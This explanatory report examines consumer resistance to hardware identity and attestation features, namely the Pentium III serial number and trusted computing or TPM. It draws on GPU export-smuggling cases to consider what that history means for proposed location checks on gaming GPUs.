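# Consumer resistance to identity and attestation features in PC hardware, and what it implies for gaming GPUs

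## What are identity, attestation and location features, and why consider them for gaming GPUs?

Personal computers contain components that can identify the machine, or prove something about it, to someone other than its owner. Most attract no attention, but a few have drawn organized protest. In 1999 Intel gave its Pentium III chip a serial number that software could read, and privacy groups called for a boycott. In 2021 Microsoft announced that Windows 11 would require a security component called a TPM, which many working PCs lacked. Microsoft's own security processor, Pluton, reached the market in 2022, and at least one large PC maker shipped PCs with it turned off.

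A similar question now applies to graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Nvidia, the leading maker, sells GeForce RTX cards to people who play PC games and data center GPUs for the servers that train and run large AI models. The United States restricts exports of its most powerful chips to China, smugglers ship them anyway, and some lawmakers want chips to have a feature that can show where they are. If gaming GPUs had such a feature, it would affect the same buying public that objected to the earlier features, so those episodes are the nearest thing to evidence on how gamers would react.

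### Four features that public debate runs together

Identity, attestation and location features differ in what they reveal and how much power they give an outsider, though critics tend to call all of them "tracking" or a "backdoor".

An identifier is a fixed number that software can read to tell one chip from every other, but it proves nothing by itself. A familiar example is a network card's hardware address, which programs read and networks log, but which an owner with the right software can replace with another.

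Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about its identity or the software it is running, which another party can check. An employer might use it to keep tampered laptops off the company network, and a game publisher might use it against cheats.

Location verification means any method of checking roughly where a chip is. A trusted server can time a signed reply from the chip, an inspector can visit, or a data center operator can file a report. The result may only identify the country or region. Geofencing goes further and makes a chip slow down or stop working outside permitted places.

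| Feature | What leaves the machine | Who receives it | Can the owner refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The number, whenever a program reads it and sends it on | Any software maker or website whose program asks for it | Only with an off switch, or software that masks the number |
| Attestation | A signature covering a fresh challenge and a summary of the software that started | The service that sent the challenge | Usually, but the service can then deny access |
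| Location verification | A signed and timed reply, or a report from an inspector or operator | The chipmaker, a government agency or a contractor | By going offline or turning the inspector away, though the checker may count silence as a failure |
| Geofencing | Whatever the location check requires | Whoever runs the location check | Not without defeating the hardware, since a missed check can itself trigger the restriction |

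A geofence needs a way to establish location, and an electronic location check needs attestation, because anyone could forge an unsigned reply. These dependencies don't run the other way. Millions of PCs can attest to their software but cannot establish where they are, and a chip could report its location for years without ever restricting its owner. Much of the argument over these features is about whether a company or government that has the harmless version will later want the restrictive one.

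An owner can turn attestation off without breaking any rule, but a bank, an employer or a game publisher may then withhold its service. Refusing becomes harder as more services require attestation. The default setting also matters, because most owners never change it. A feature will reach few machines if it ships turned off, but nearly all of them if it ships turned on, even with an off switch deep in a menu.

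### How attestation works

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is the most common attesting component in PCs. It stores keys, records which software started and can attest to that record. It may be a separate chip on the motherboard or a protected function inside the main processor. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, publishes the specification, and Windows 11 requires version 2.0. The TPM is a root of trust, the small part of a chip that holds secret keys and whose reports the rest of the system relies on. It does not inspect or block programs. Other features block software, such as Secure Boot, which starts only software signed with an accepted key.

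Suppose a company admits laptops to its network only if they have started approved software. The work begins when the laptop powers on. Startup runs in stages, with each program loading the next. Before handing over, each program computes a fingerprint of its successor, a short number that changes if any part of the successor changes, and passes that fingerprint to the TPM. The TPM holds a running value R, and on receiving a fingerprint m it replaces R with

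R′ = H(R ‖ m)

where ‖ joins the two numbers end to end and H is the function that makes fingerprints. Software can add to this value but cannot set it to a number of its choosing, and only a restart clears it. The final R therefore depends on every program in the chain and on their order. A malicious program that loads third cannot erase its trace, because the second program recorded its fingerprint before it ran.

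When the laptop tries to join the network, the company's server sends it a fresh random number n, called a nonce. The TPM signs the nonce together with R, using a private key k that never leaves the TPM:

σ = Sign(k; n, R)

The laptop returns the signature σ, the value R, and a certificate that ties the matching public key to a genuine TPM. The server then makes three checks. A valid signature shows that a genuine TPM produced the reply. The presence of n shows that the TPM produced it just now. Finally, the server compares R with the values that approved software would give. If any check fails, the laptop stays off the network.

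Any program that reads a bare serial number once can repeat it from any machine, and so can anyone who intercepts it. An attacker who records an attestation reply cannot reuse it in this way, because the next challenge will contain a different nonce. If the nonce has 128 random bits, the chance that an old reply fits a new challenge is one in 2^128.

Printed serial numbers have the same weakness. In a pending smuggling case, prosecutors allege that a group diverted servers made by Super Micro Computer, a California manufacturer, to China and stocked a Southeast Asian warehouse with nonworking dummies to satisfy inspectors. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers there in August 2025. That December, just before a Commerce Department inspection, a camera recorded the broker Willy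 Sun and others with a hair dryer. According to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*, they were loosening labels and serial-number stickers from genuine server boxes and dummy servers, then reattaching them to make the dummies look genuine. Sun has since pleaded guilty on four counts, while Wally Liaw, a Super Micro co-founder, has pleaded not guilty.

A dummy server has no working chip and no key, so a signed challenge would have exposed it at once. But attestation alone would not have shown where the real servers were. The conspirators could have forwarded each challenge over the internet to a genuine machine in China and sent its reply back to the inspector. Attestation proves that a particular chip took part in the exchange but not where that chip is, so designers of electronic location checks also time the reply.

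Attestation can also weaken privacy. A signing key unique to one chip identifies that chip, so a service that collects attestations can recognize the same machine each time, unless the designers add a step that hides which chip signed.

### Why gaming GPUs come into it

Export enforcement still relies largely on paperwork, and prosecutions show how easily it can be evaded. EconoTimes describes a Tampa case in which the stated buyer of the GPUs was a real estate firm that had never completed a deal. In Houston, prosecutors say, a warehouse removed Nvidia's markings from the goods and labeled them with a brand that did not exist. Shipments from Los Angeles carried documents for Malaysia or Singapore that looked valid on departure, since neither destination required a license at the time. The Commerce Department announced in November 2026 that advanced chips bound for those two countries, and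 for Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, would need licenses unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. The change closes one route but still relies on truthful declarations about the buyer. A chip that could show its location after the sale would reduce the need to rely on those declarations.

The argument extends to gaming GPUs because they can do some of the same work as data center GPUs. AI models consist mostly of large tables of numbers, which a GPU multiplies and adds much as it does when drawing a game scene. Memory is the main constraint. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 140 gigabytes for the parameters alone. The GeForce RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory and the newer RTX 5090 has 32, while Nvidia's H100, a data center GPU from the same period as the 4090, has 80. Holding that model takes two H100s, five RTX 5090s or six RTX 4090s.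 The gaming cards also lack the fast links that let data center GPUs work together as one machine. They are better suited to smaller models, and are better for running models than for training them.

The clearest evidence that smugglers handle gaming cards comes from an August 2025 case in California against two Chinese nationals, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, and their company, ALX Solutions. Freifeld reported for Reuters that the pair are accused of illegally shipping GeForce RTX 4090 cards as well as H100 data center chips, both of which require a license for export to China. The company had bought more than 200 H100s from Super Micro, declaring that the end users were in Singapore and Japan. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint Alleging They Illegally Shipped to China* lists at least 21 shipments to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia.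 Companies in Hong Kong and China, rather than the forwarders, paid for the goods, including one payment of $1 million. Neither account gives the number or value of the gaming cards, and the department's announcement focuses on the H100.

A larger case followed in October 2026. *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named in alleged $300 million NVIDIA smuggling scheme* (Connor, 2026) names the two gaming cards in its headline, while the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer Servers* (2026) describes the goods as "high-end computer servers" containing American GPUs. The defendant, Greg Lui, owns the California reseller EarthMade Computer. According to *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026), from 2023 to 2024 Lui and others allegedly bought restricted servers, filed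 false documents about the servers' users and destinations, and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024.

The dates and prices suggest that this case has less to do with gaming than the headline implies. The RTX 5090 went on sale in January 2025, after the period that Kovar gives for the alleged scheme, so it is unlikely to have been part of the cargo. Kovar also describes a transaction in which Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each. Eight RTX 5090s would have cost about $16,000 at their launch price, so a $280,000 server almost certainly holds data center GPUs. The case may still involve some RTX 4090s, but it is weak evidence of a large trade in gaming cards.

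For *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), Gamers Nexus, a PC hardware outlet with a largely gamer audience, sent a team through Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan. The team met independent repair shops that salvage parts from the dead circuit boards of banned GPUs and rebuild them by hand with more memory than Nvidia's own versions have. The extra memory is useful because doubling it on an RTX 4090 would cut the six cards in the example above to three. The team also spoke to a buyer in the United States who strips video cards and ships only the GPUs to Chinese companies, and one of the outlet's viewers met a smuggler who drove around several western states with a GPU testing rig in a Prius. Gamers Nexus puts the black market in high-end AI GPUs at billions of dollars a year, but doesn't give a separate figure for gaming cards.

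These conversions also affect where a location feature could go. If traders routinely move GPUs from one board to another, a feature on the board or in its replaceable software would be lost in the move. It would have to be in the GPU itself, so every buyer of that chip would have the feature, including the great majority who never take the chip abroad.

On the evidence so far, gaming GPUs are a small part of the smuggling of Nvidia hardware to China. According to Kovar, the Super Micro indictment concerns $2.5 billion worth of servers. Smugglers would have to move about 1.25 million RTX 5090s, at their launch price of $1,999, to match that sum. Prosecutors in Taiwan allege that 74 servers built around Nvidia's recent B300 data center chip reached China in one scheme. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports the seizure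 of more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash in a smaller case. Court cases probably understate the gaming trade, since a person can buy cards one at a time in a shop and no auditor will count them. But that trade would have to be many times larger than anything prosecutors have described to rival the trade in servers.

The stronger reason to consider gaming GPUs is that smugglers would have more reason to buy them if location checks made data center GPUs hard to divert. A rule that excluded gaming cards would then leave a gap of unknown size. But checks on gaming GPUs would affect many more people, in their own homes, for a much smaller gain per chip. Checks on data center GPUs involve a limited set of companies that already answer to auditors and export lawyers. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress on location checks for exported chips, came to exclude gaming GPUs.

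### How to recognize resistance

Complaints about new PC features are common, and most have no effect. Comparing episodes therefore requires checking each one for the same signs of resistance. Four signs cover most of what buyers and their representatives can do.

Public protest, which includes petitions, boycott calls, critical press coverage and formal complaints by advocacy groups, is the easiest sign of resistance to see. It is also the weakest, because a few hundred motivated people can produce a lot of it and signing a petition takes little effort. A boycott call counts only as protest unless sales fall.

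Lost sales would matter most to a manufacturer, but they are the hardest form of resistance to establish. People put off buying a PC or a graphics card for many reasons, above all price, so a fall in sales is evidence of resistance only if something links it to the feature: a survey, the company's own admission, or a rival product without the feature that sold better at the same time. Lost sales here also include owners who keep an older version, even when the upgrade is free and the company loses no money immediately.

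Some people buy the product and then disable or bypass the feature. This technical avoidance ranges from changing a setting to installing modified software or a tool that skips a compatibility check. It can spread widely without public argument, and it can weaken the other signs of resistance, because people who have found a way around a feature have less reason to protest or shop elsewhere.

The last sign is action by lawmakers or regulators, such as a bill, an investigation, a ruling or a purchasing ban. A complaint to a regulator counts as protest until the regulator acts on it. Official action can be decisive even when few consumers care, because a manufacturer can wait out a boycott more easily than a legal order. These signs may or may not explain the outcome, which is whether the manufacturer then withdraws the feature, changes the default setting or carries on.

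## What did the Pentium III serial number do, and why did Intel withdraw it?

Intel announced the Pentium III's serial number on January 20, 1999, about five weeks before the processor went on sale. Within a week the company changed the default setting from on to off, and fifteen months later it decided to leave the number out of its next processor design. No American court or regulator ordered either step, and Intel had a record year in between. This makes the episode a fair test of what protest can achieve without a visible loss of sales, although other factors also counted against the number.

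### How the number worked

Intel set the number in the silicon during manufacture, according to a company FAQ that Shimpi quotes in *Intel Pentium III* (1999). Intel (1999) explained in an application note how programmers could assemble the 96-bit number from two parts. The upper 32 bits gave the processor's type, family, model and revision, so they were the same for every chip of one version. The lower 64 bits distinguished individual chips. Programs read both parts with CPUID, an instruction they already used to identify the kind of processor. Any application could run it without the operating system's permission.

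Sixty-four bits allow about 1.8 × 10^19 numbers, far more than Intel could use. But the application note warned programmers not to assume that a number was unique, because a processor running outside its rated specification might return the wrong number, which could match another machine's.

A second instruction turned the feature off by setting one bit in a control register, a small storage slot inside the processor. After that, CPUID no longer returned the number. No instruction could clear the bit until the processor restarted, so a program that arrived later could not undo the owner's choice. But the number became readable again at every restart, and something had to turn it off each time.

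Intel offered two ways to turn the serial number off. Brian Gladman, an adviser to the British group Cyber-Rights & Cyber-Liberties, met Intel representatives in early February 1999 and examined both. According to his *Report on the Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number Feature* (1999), a small utility could turn the number off whenever Windows started, and Intel recommended that it do so by default. PC makers could also add a setting to the BIOS, the firmware that runs before Windows, but Intel recommended that this setting leave the number on by default.

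The two recommendations together left a gap. The firmware would leave the number readable, and the utility would run only after Windows began to load. Until then, Windows could read the number, and so could any installed program set to run at startup. Installing software often involved a restart anyway, so a determined software company could collect the number without the owner noticing. Gladman expected the utility to deter only ethical software suppliers. The BIOS setting would deter all suppliers, though not hackers or intelligence agencies. However, most owners would lack either the setting or the confidence to change it.

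A website could read the serial number only if the visitor's browser downloaded and ran a small program. Browsers normally warned the visitor first, but the warning asked whether the visitor trusted the site, so someone who clicked "yes" to see an animation might also hand over the serial number. Some press reports exaggerated the risk by describing a chip that broadcast its number to every website.

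### What it could and could not prove

Intel promoted the number mainly as a way to secure online commerce. A bank could record the serial number of a customer's PC with the customer's name and password, and refuse a login from any other machine. A thief would then need the PC as well as the password. Intel also expected companies to use the number to track their computers, and software publishers to use it to tie each copy of a program to one machine.

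The weakness of the banking idea is that the bank must trust software it doesn't control. Suppose the bank has recorded a PC's serial number and accepts a login if the PC sends the same number. The software that sends it runs on a machine controlled by the person logging in. Schneier (1999), in *Intel's Processor ID*, pointed out that a modified operating system could intercept the bank's request and return any number. He compared the scheme to a national identity card that merchants may not look at, so they must ask for the number and accept whatever the customer says.

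A 64-bit number is too long to guess, but an impostor could steal it. Every site that used the scheme would hold a copy, and a dishonest employee or a burglar at any of them could use it to impersonate the owner at all the others. The serial number was in effect a password that its owner could not change and had to give to every site. Signed attestation avoids this problem because the secret key never leaves the chip.

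Schneier predicted that patches to randomize the number would appear within days of the chip going on sale, and that people with something to hide would install them while most others would not. The number could therefore be used to track honest users but not to authenticate dishonest ones.

The serial number still offered some protection, since a thief who had a stolen password but didn't know N would fail to log in. Gladman accepted that it might add a layer of protection, though he thought insecure PCs would keep the gain small. Network World's *Identify the user, not the processor* (1999) judged it "only marginally useful for e-commerce". The number was more useful for asset tracking, since a company's employees rarely have a reason to forge the number of an office PC. But companies could already use the network card's address or a number stored on the hard disk, so the improvement was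 modest.

Both Schneier and Gladman saw more value in tracing stolen processors, a use Intel did not intend to pursue. Thieves were hijacking trucks to get Pentium II chips, and a database of stolen numbers would have let any buyer check a chip before paying. An unsigned number works here because the buyer has the chip in hand and can read it with trusted software. It fails when the person checking is at the other end of a network, as anyone checking on an exported GPU from another country would be.

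The privacy objection was that every site would see the same number. Websites already used cookies, small files that let a site recognize a returning visitor, but one site's cookie could not identify that visitor to another site. In *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside* (1999), Barry Steinhardt of the American Civil Liberties Union compared the serial number to a Social Security number that would follow people around the internet. In *Hardware-Based ID, Rights Management, and Trusted Systems*, Weinberg (2000) argued that unrelated companies could use a common identifier to merge their records on a person into one dossier, and that publishers could use it to charge each customer a different price. Weinberg added that publishers did not need a common identifier to control copying, because cryptographic methods could give each customer a different identity for each purpose.

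Intel promised not to keep a list of which customer had which number. This addressed possible misuse by Intel, but critics were mainly worried about misuse by others.

### Five days to the first concession

Intel originally planned to ship the chip with the serial number turned on. Owners could turn it off, but it would turn back on at every restart. On January 22, Edward Markey, a senior Democrat on a House consumer protection subcommittee, urged Intel to reconsider. On January 25, three groups announced a boycott: the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) in Washington, the New Jersey lobby group Junkbusters, and Privacy International in London. They changed Intel's "Intel Inside" logo to read "Big Brother Inside".

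Intel gave way about four hours later, according to Associated Press' *Intel to change Pentium III due to privacy concerns* (1999). Intel said the number would be off by default on chips it had not yet produced and distributed, and that it would give away software to turn it off on the rest. The company had already met EPIC and Junkbusters the week before. Its spokesman Howard High told Computerworld New Zealand that Intel had made the decision that morning, so that people who weren't "technologically savvy" would not have the number on automatically. The boycott may have hastened a decision that was already close.

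David Banisar of EPIC objected that websites could still require the number for entry, so an off switch would protect only people willing to stay out. After a two-hour meeting with Intel on January 28, reported by Tech Monitor, the organizers rejected the software fix. They wanted Intel to disable the number at the factory and recall the chips it had already made, Brand wrote in *Intel Chip ID and Privacy* (1999), and they threatened to extend the boycott to PC makers. Also on January 28, the ACLU and three other organizations wrote to Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett, that the number endangered anonymity "whether the default is on or off".

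GayToday's *Intel Chip Ban to be Introduced in Arizona* reports that Steve May, a Republican state legislator, announced on January 27 that he would introduce a bill to ban the sale and manufacture of chips with serial numbers. His plan would also have stopped state agencies from buying computers with processor serial numbers. Intel, which had a major plant in Chandler, Arizona, asked for a meeting. Accounts of the dispute from 2000 and later do not mention a ban taking effect.

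### The off switch fails

Intel's concession depended on PC makers, which it did not control. At a preview of the chip on February 17, Intel said that many makers of consumer PCs would ship the utility with the number off, but that the utility was "not an issue" for corporate buyers. Jason Catlett, the president of Junkbusters, called the January promise a "sleight of hand" because PC makers had always controlled the setting. High replied in CNNfn's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999) that the utility would be available for every machine, on a CD if necessary.

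Shortly before the launch, Andreas Stiller of the German magazine *c't* described a way for software to turn the number back on after Intel's utility had turned it off. His method used the processor's "deep sleep" power-saving mode. Leaving that mode could involve a reset, which made the number readable again. Intel answered that the utility checked the setting every 15 seconds and would turn the number off again, Computerworld New Zealand reported. That was a poor defense, since a program can read a number in a tiny fraction of a second. Intel's better point was that the magazine had apparently not yet demonstrated the method.

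On March 10, less than two weeks after the chip's launch, Zero-Knowledge Systems (1999), a Montreal company that sold privacy software, announced that its programmer Mario Contestabile had written a small web program that got around the utility. The program copied the serial number into a cookie file while the utility still showed the number as off. Zero-Knowledge stood to gain from the publicity, but it put the program on its website, where Pentium III owners could test it on their own machines.

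Intel's stronger remedy was the BIOS setting, which it had added partly because of such criticism. Some PC makers agreed to include the setting and others did not. IBM said it would use the setting to disable the number, although Intel recommended leaving it on. As a result, some PCs shipped with the number disabled in the BIOS, while on others it stayed readable until the owner installed Intel's utility.

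### What governments did

The Center for Democracy and Technology and three other advocacy groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on February 26, the day of the launch. They wanted the agency to halt shipments of computers with the number, require PC makers to turn it off securely in machines they already had, and open an inquiry, according to the World Socialist Web Site (1999). They called Intel's conduct deceptive because the company had advertised a security feature without mentioning privacy. The FTC told Tech Monitor that it would seriously consider the matter, but it issued no order against the serial number.

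The issue reached the European Parliament through a commissioned study, *Encryption and cryptosystems in electronic surveillance* (Leprévost, 1999). Leprévost noted that Intel had more than 80 percent of the market for PC processors, so its serial number could become a standard by default. Leprévost urged parliamentary committees to ask the US National Security Agency and the FBI what part they had played in creating the number, and to have independent experts assess the risk of surveillance and forgery. If the findings justified it, the committees should consider legal measures to keep such chips out of computers meant for Europeans. This was conditional advice from a consultant, though later accounts sometimes say that the European Parliament considered a ban.

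European law might have limited the number's use without a ban on selling the chip. Gladman thought that reading the number against an owner's wishes would almost certainly be a crime under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, and that some uses might breach the EU's data protection directive. Both laws would have applied to the software company that read the number.

China took the firmest action. *The Wolf Has Come* (Cao, 1999), published in the military newspaper *PLA Daily* on August 25, reported that the Ministry of Information Industry had told Chinese computer makers to disable the number. Even with it disabled, government computers with a Pentium III could not connect directly to the internet and could run only alone or on internal networks. Cao was concerned about foreign espionage and China's dependence on Intel and Microsoft, and called for a Chinese operating system. Intel's High told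 Tech Monitor that, as far as he knew, the Chinese government could still buy Pentium III systems with the number turned off.

### Did the boycott cost Intel sales?

Public protest was strong for a few weeks. At least ten organizations joined the boycott or the FTC complaint, and the story reached the front page of *The New York Times*. The technology newsletter *The Scoop* reported that an informal poll of *Windows Magazine* readers drew hundreds of posts, almost all hostile to Intel. Such polls mostly attract people who are already angry, and what they say about their next PC doesn't reliably predict what they buy. The Dutch trade paper *Computable* observed in its coverage of the European study that the American protest had lost force fairly quickly.

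Intel's results for 1999 show no damage. Intel (2000) reported revenue of $29.4 billion, up 12 percent from 1998, with record shipments of microprocessors in the fourth quarter. In Intel's *1999 annual report*, the company's leaders described European sales as solid and called the Pentium III their "fastest ramping processor ever", meaning it had reached high volume faster than any earlier chip.

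A boycott could still have caused a small loss of sales that these totals don't show. One percent of Intel's revenue that year was $294 million, and a loss of that size would not have been visible beside growth of $3.1 billion. Intel had also planned to spend more than $300 million on advertising the Pentium III, which may have won over some buyers whom the controversy had put off.

No lost sales can be shown, but if customers did leave, most would have gone to AMD, Intel's main rival in PC processors. *Pentium III launched Feb 28, 1999* (2025), a retrospective by a computing blogger, says that some privacy-minded people did switch, but gives no number. AMD released its Athlon processor in 1999, and according to a later FTC complaint against Intel (2009), PC makers recognized that AMD's new chips had overtaken Intel's in performance and quality. Someone who bought an Athlon that autumn may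 therefore simply have wanted a faster PC. Before the Athlon, a boycott was hard to join because Intel made about 85 percent of the world's computer processors.

How often owners disabled the serial number themselves is just as hard to measure. No one seems to have counted how many used the utility or the BIOS setting, and many didn't need to because their machines arrived with the number off.

### Why Intel dropped it

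McCullagh (2000) published the first report of the withdrawal, *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette chip*, on April 27, 2000, citing an anonymous source inside Intel. Intel later sold Willamette as the Pentium 4. The source said that a management committee had heard from marketing, privacy and engineering staff who opposed the number, and had decided that the benefits of the planned security features would not outweigh the "bad rep". The committee also dropped hardware support for digital certificates, which banks would have liked.

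Intel publicly confirmed the omission a week later. In Nextgov's *Intel* (2000), spokesman George Alfs added that the number would stay in the Pentium III. In The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (2000), Intel officially denied that pressure from privacy groups had led it to drop the feature. When pressed, the spokesman conceded "an element of negativity" around serial numbers. Another spokesman said that security companies had not adopted the feature. Microsoft told The Register that it had never used the number and knew of no software company that had. Dinant found in *Law and technology convergence in the data protection field* (2001) that banks had not adopted it either.

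The anonymous account and the official one both describe a feature with few users and a bad reputation, so they differ less than they seem to. The protest caused the bad reputation, and the lack of software that used the number gave Intel little reason to tolerate it. Intel had planned to build further security features on the number in 2000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Latest News from AMD and Intel*, so keeping it would have risked new protests with each addition.

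The protest probably also contributed to the lack of software. In January 1999 Intel conceded that the number would be off by default, so a bank that wanted to rely on it would have had to ask each customer to open the utility, change the setting and restart the PC. It is uncertain how much difference this made, because the number was so easy to forge that banks would have had good reason to ignore it even if every PC had shipped with it on.

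PC makers' reluctance had a similar effect, because IBM's decision and the uneven adoption of the BIOS setting meant that software companies could not count on finding the serial number. But there is no evidence that PC makers asked Intel to remove the number, and they could satisfy worried customers by changing a setting.

Regulatory risk explains the first concession better than the final withdrawal. In January 1999 Intel was preparing for an antitrust trial against the FTC, due to start on March 9. The case concerned technical information that Intel had allegedly withheld from three other companies, not privacy, but Intel had good reason to avoid giving the agency another grievance. American officials were also opening talks in Europe on the day of the boycott, to persuade the EU that the United States protected personal data adequately. Much of this pressure had gone by the time the committee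 met. The antitrust case had been settled through a consent order, which the FTC's *In the Matter of Intel Corporation* dates to August 1999, and PC makers could comply with China's order by turning the number off. The anonymous source did not mention regulators.

Intel probably withdrew the serial number because it had both a bad reputation and too few users. If banks and software companies had come to depend on it, Intel would have had paying partners who wanted it despite the criticism, and might well have kept it. This limits what the episode can predict about location checks on GPUs. Their main user would be a government, which does not need software companies to adopt the feature. Intel's easy first concession was to ship the serial number turned off, but a location check that ships turned off would be of little use against smugglers.

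### Why other serial numbers caused less trouble

Brand noted at the time that Sun Microsystems already put readable serial numbers on its UltraSPARC processors, and some business software used similar numbers on workstations to enforce licenses. These drew little protest. The buyers were mostly organizations with technical staff, and they had agreed by contract to what the numbers were for. Intel put its number in a chip for home PCs, turned it on by default, and promoted it as a way for websites to recognize people. Nvidia also sells to both organizations and home users, so a feature that companies tolerate in data center GPUs could still anger people who buy gaming cards.

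Microsoft faced a similar dispute in March 1999, when *The New York Times* reported that Office 97 put an identifier, based on the computer's network card, into every document. According to Dinant, Microsoft released one program to stop the practice and another to remove the identifier from existing files, and announced that Office 2000 would not insert such numbers. It could do this quickly because the identifier existed only in software. Intel could not remove the number from chips it had already sold, and it never agreed to a recall, so its withdrawal applied only to later processors.

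The Pentium 4 shipped without the number, as a later Intel manual confirms, and the last version of the Pentium III lacked it too. According to the 2025 retrospective, Intel added a largely equivalent feature, the Protected Processor Identification Number, starting with its Ivy Bridge generation, and AMD has had its own since Zen 2. Ordinary programs cannot read these numbers directly because access requires operating-system privileges. Neither company publicized the feature much, and no boycott followed.

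In 2000, Intel said that newer technologies would do the serial number's job better. It cited the work of the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, an industry consortium it belonged to. The alliance's designs led to the TPM.

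## Why did critics object to attestation before Windows required it?

The public dispute began in June 2002, when Microsoft announced Palladium, a plan to add hardware-backed security to Windows. The Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, which brought together Microsoft, Intel, IBM, HP and AMD, had published its own specification in 2000, and IBM was already selling ThinkPad laptops with a matching chip. By the end of 2003, the alliance had become the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), and Microsoft had renamed Palladium the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base.

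Seth Schoen analyzed these plans for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group. *Trusted Computing* (Schoen, 2003) described four features. Memory curtaining would stop programs from reading one another's memory. A protected path between the keyboard, the program and the screen would stop other software from recording keystrokes. Sealed storage would encrypt a file so that only the same software on the same machine could open it, because the TPM would release the key only if its running value R matched the value at the time of encryption. The fourth feature was remote attestation. Schoen thought all four could improve security, but he objected to the way attestation worked.

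### What the critics feared and the designers denied

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, put the first version of his critique online on June 26, 2002. In the expanded version, *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003), he predicted that record companies would sell songs that buyers could play only a few times, and that courts would order software companies to delete documents from PCs remotely. He expected the largest economic effect to be lock-in. He argued that a software company is worth roughly what all its customers would have to spend to switch to a rival, so a dominant company gains by making switching harder. For example, a law firm that held protected documents from a thousand clients would need permission from each of them before it could move the files out of Microsoft Office.

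Anderson also traced the project to the Pentium III serial number, saying that the public reaction to it made Intel pause, form the alliance and "seek safety in numbers". He gave no evidence of Intel's motive, although Intel did point to the alliance's work when it dropped the number.

Richard Stallman, the founder of the Free Software Foundation, called the plan "treacherous computing". In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, he warned that some versions might prevent a PC from running a free operating system.

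David Safford of IBM Research, who had tested one of the chips under Windows and Linux, wrote the designers' most detailed reply. In *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA/Palladium/DRM*, Safford (2002) said critics had confused the alliance's chip with Palladium and with digital rights management (DRM), the technology that restricts copying of films and music. He said the chip only answered requests and could not control which programs ran. The specification contained neither the list of approved hardware nor the list of revoked serial numbers that Anderson had described as existing features. The chip also was not designed to resist physical attack by its owner, which DRM would require. Safford called DRM "stupid", but he thought condemning the chip for supporting it was like banning encryption because terrorists use it.

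Safford was right about the chip. Anderson's 2003 version describes it as a passive component and says Microsoft's planned Palladium software would check for approved hardware instead. But Safford expressly declined to defend Palladium, and he said little about attestation because IBM's customers had not asked for it. IBM had never recorded its chips' endorsement keys, the unique keys that would let a chip prove to an outside party that it was genuine, though Safford accepted that a manufacturer could record them.

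### The objection to attestation

Schoen's objection is harder to answer than Anderson's or Stallman's, because it accepts nearly everything that Safford said about the chip. It needs no hidden spying and no ban on any program. It can be put in four steps:

1. Without attestation, an online service cannot reliably find out what software a PC is running, because the owner can make the PC report anything.
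2. Attestation gives the service a reliable answer that the owner can withhold but cannot falsify.
3. The service can therefore refuse any PC that withholds an answer or runs software the service has not approved.
4. Owners who need the service must then run the software it chooses.

Control over the PC thus moves from the owner to the service, even if no personal data leaks. Owners still had that control in 2003, and Schoen gave three examples of its use that attestation could have blocked. Some banks "required" Microsoft's browser, so customers set other browsers to identify themselves as Microsoft's. When Microsoft's MSN site briefly turned away rival browsers, their users got in the same way. The developers of Samba, a free file server, had studied how Windows machines communicate and written a substitute that Windows PCs treated as another Windows machine.

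Designers replied that attestation was voluntary. Schoen answered that people would face enormous pressure to agree if refusing meant losing access. He repeated the point to Intel in December 2003 in *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8*, warning that owners could lose control even if the technology shipped as opt-in.

### When does the objection hold?

The fourth step depends on how badly the owner needs the service. A newspaper site that demanded attestation would mostly lose readers to other newspapers, but a tax authority, an employer or the only messaging service a person's friends use could demand it and lose almost nobody. Schoen wrote of "anyone with market power". For a service without that power, the argument shows only that it can inconvenience some of its customers.

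The service also has to consider how many customers it would turn away. Suppose a bank earns $100 a year from each of a million customers, and 30 percent of them have PCs that cannot attest. Refusing them would cost up to $30 million a year, so attestation would have to save the bank about $43 a year in fraud on each remaining customer. If only 1 percent cannot attest, the figure falls to about $1. The threat grows as the hardware spreads, even if the hardware works the same way, so Microsoft's later decision to make the TPM compulsory for Windows 11 mattered even to people who had no objection to the chip.

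For attestation to work, the service must also be able to recognize an acceptable answer. If PCs in use had 1,000 firmware versions and 20 versions of the Windows startup program, the service might have to recognize 20,000 values of R, and the list would grow with every update. The hardware must also prevent its owner from extracting the TPM's signing key, since anyone who has the key can sign false reports.

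PCs met these conditions poorly for many years. Anderson had warned that by 2008 the consequences of turning trusted computing off might be "simply intolerable", but most people could still bank and shop online without attestation. In a 2015 postscript to his essay, Stallman called the TPM "a total failure" as a means of enforcing DRM and concluded that the TPMs then in PCs were not dangerous.

He reversed that judgment in 2022, writing that TPM 2.0 did support remote attestation. His example of actual harm came from phones. Google's Play Integrity service lets an app check that a phone runs an official version of Android, and some banking apps refuse to run on GrapheneOS, a modified version. Schoen's argument fits phones better than it fit PCs, because Google can identify the official versions, nearly every customer has one, and a bank loses very little by refusing the rest. Customers can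 still change banks, so their loss of control is real but limited.

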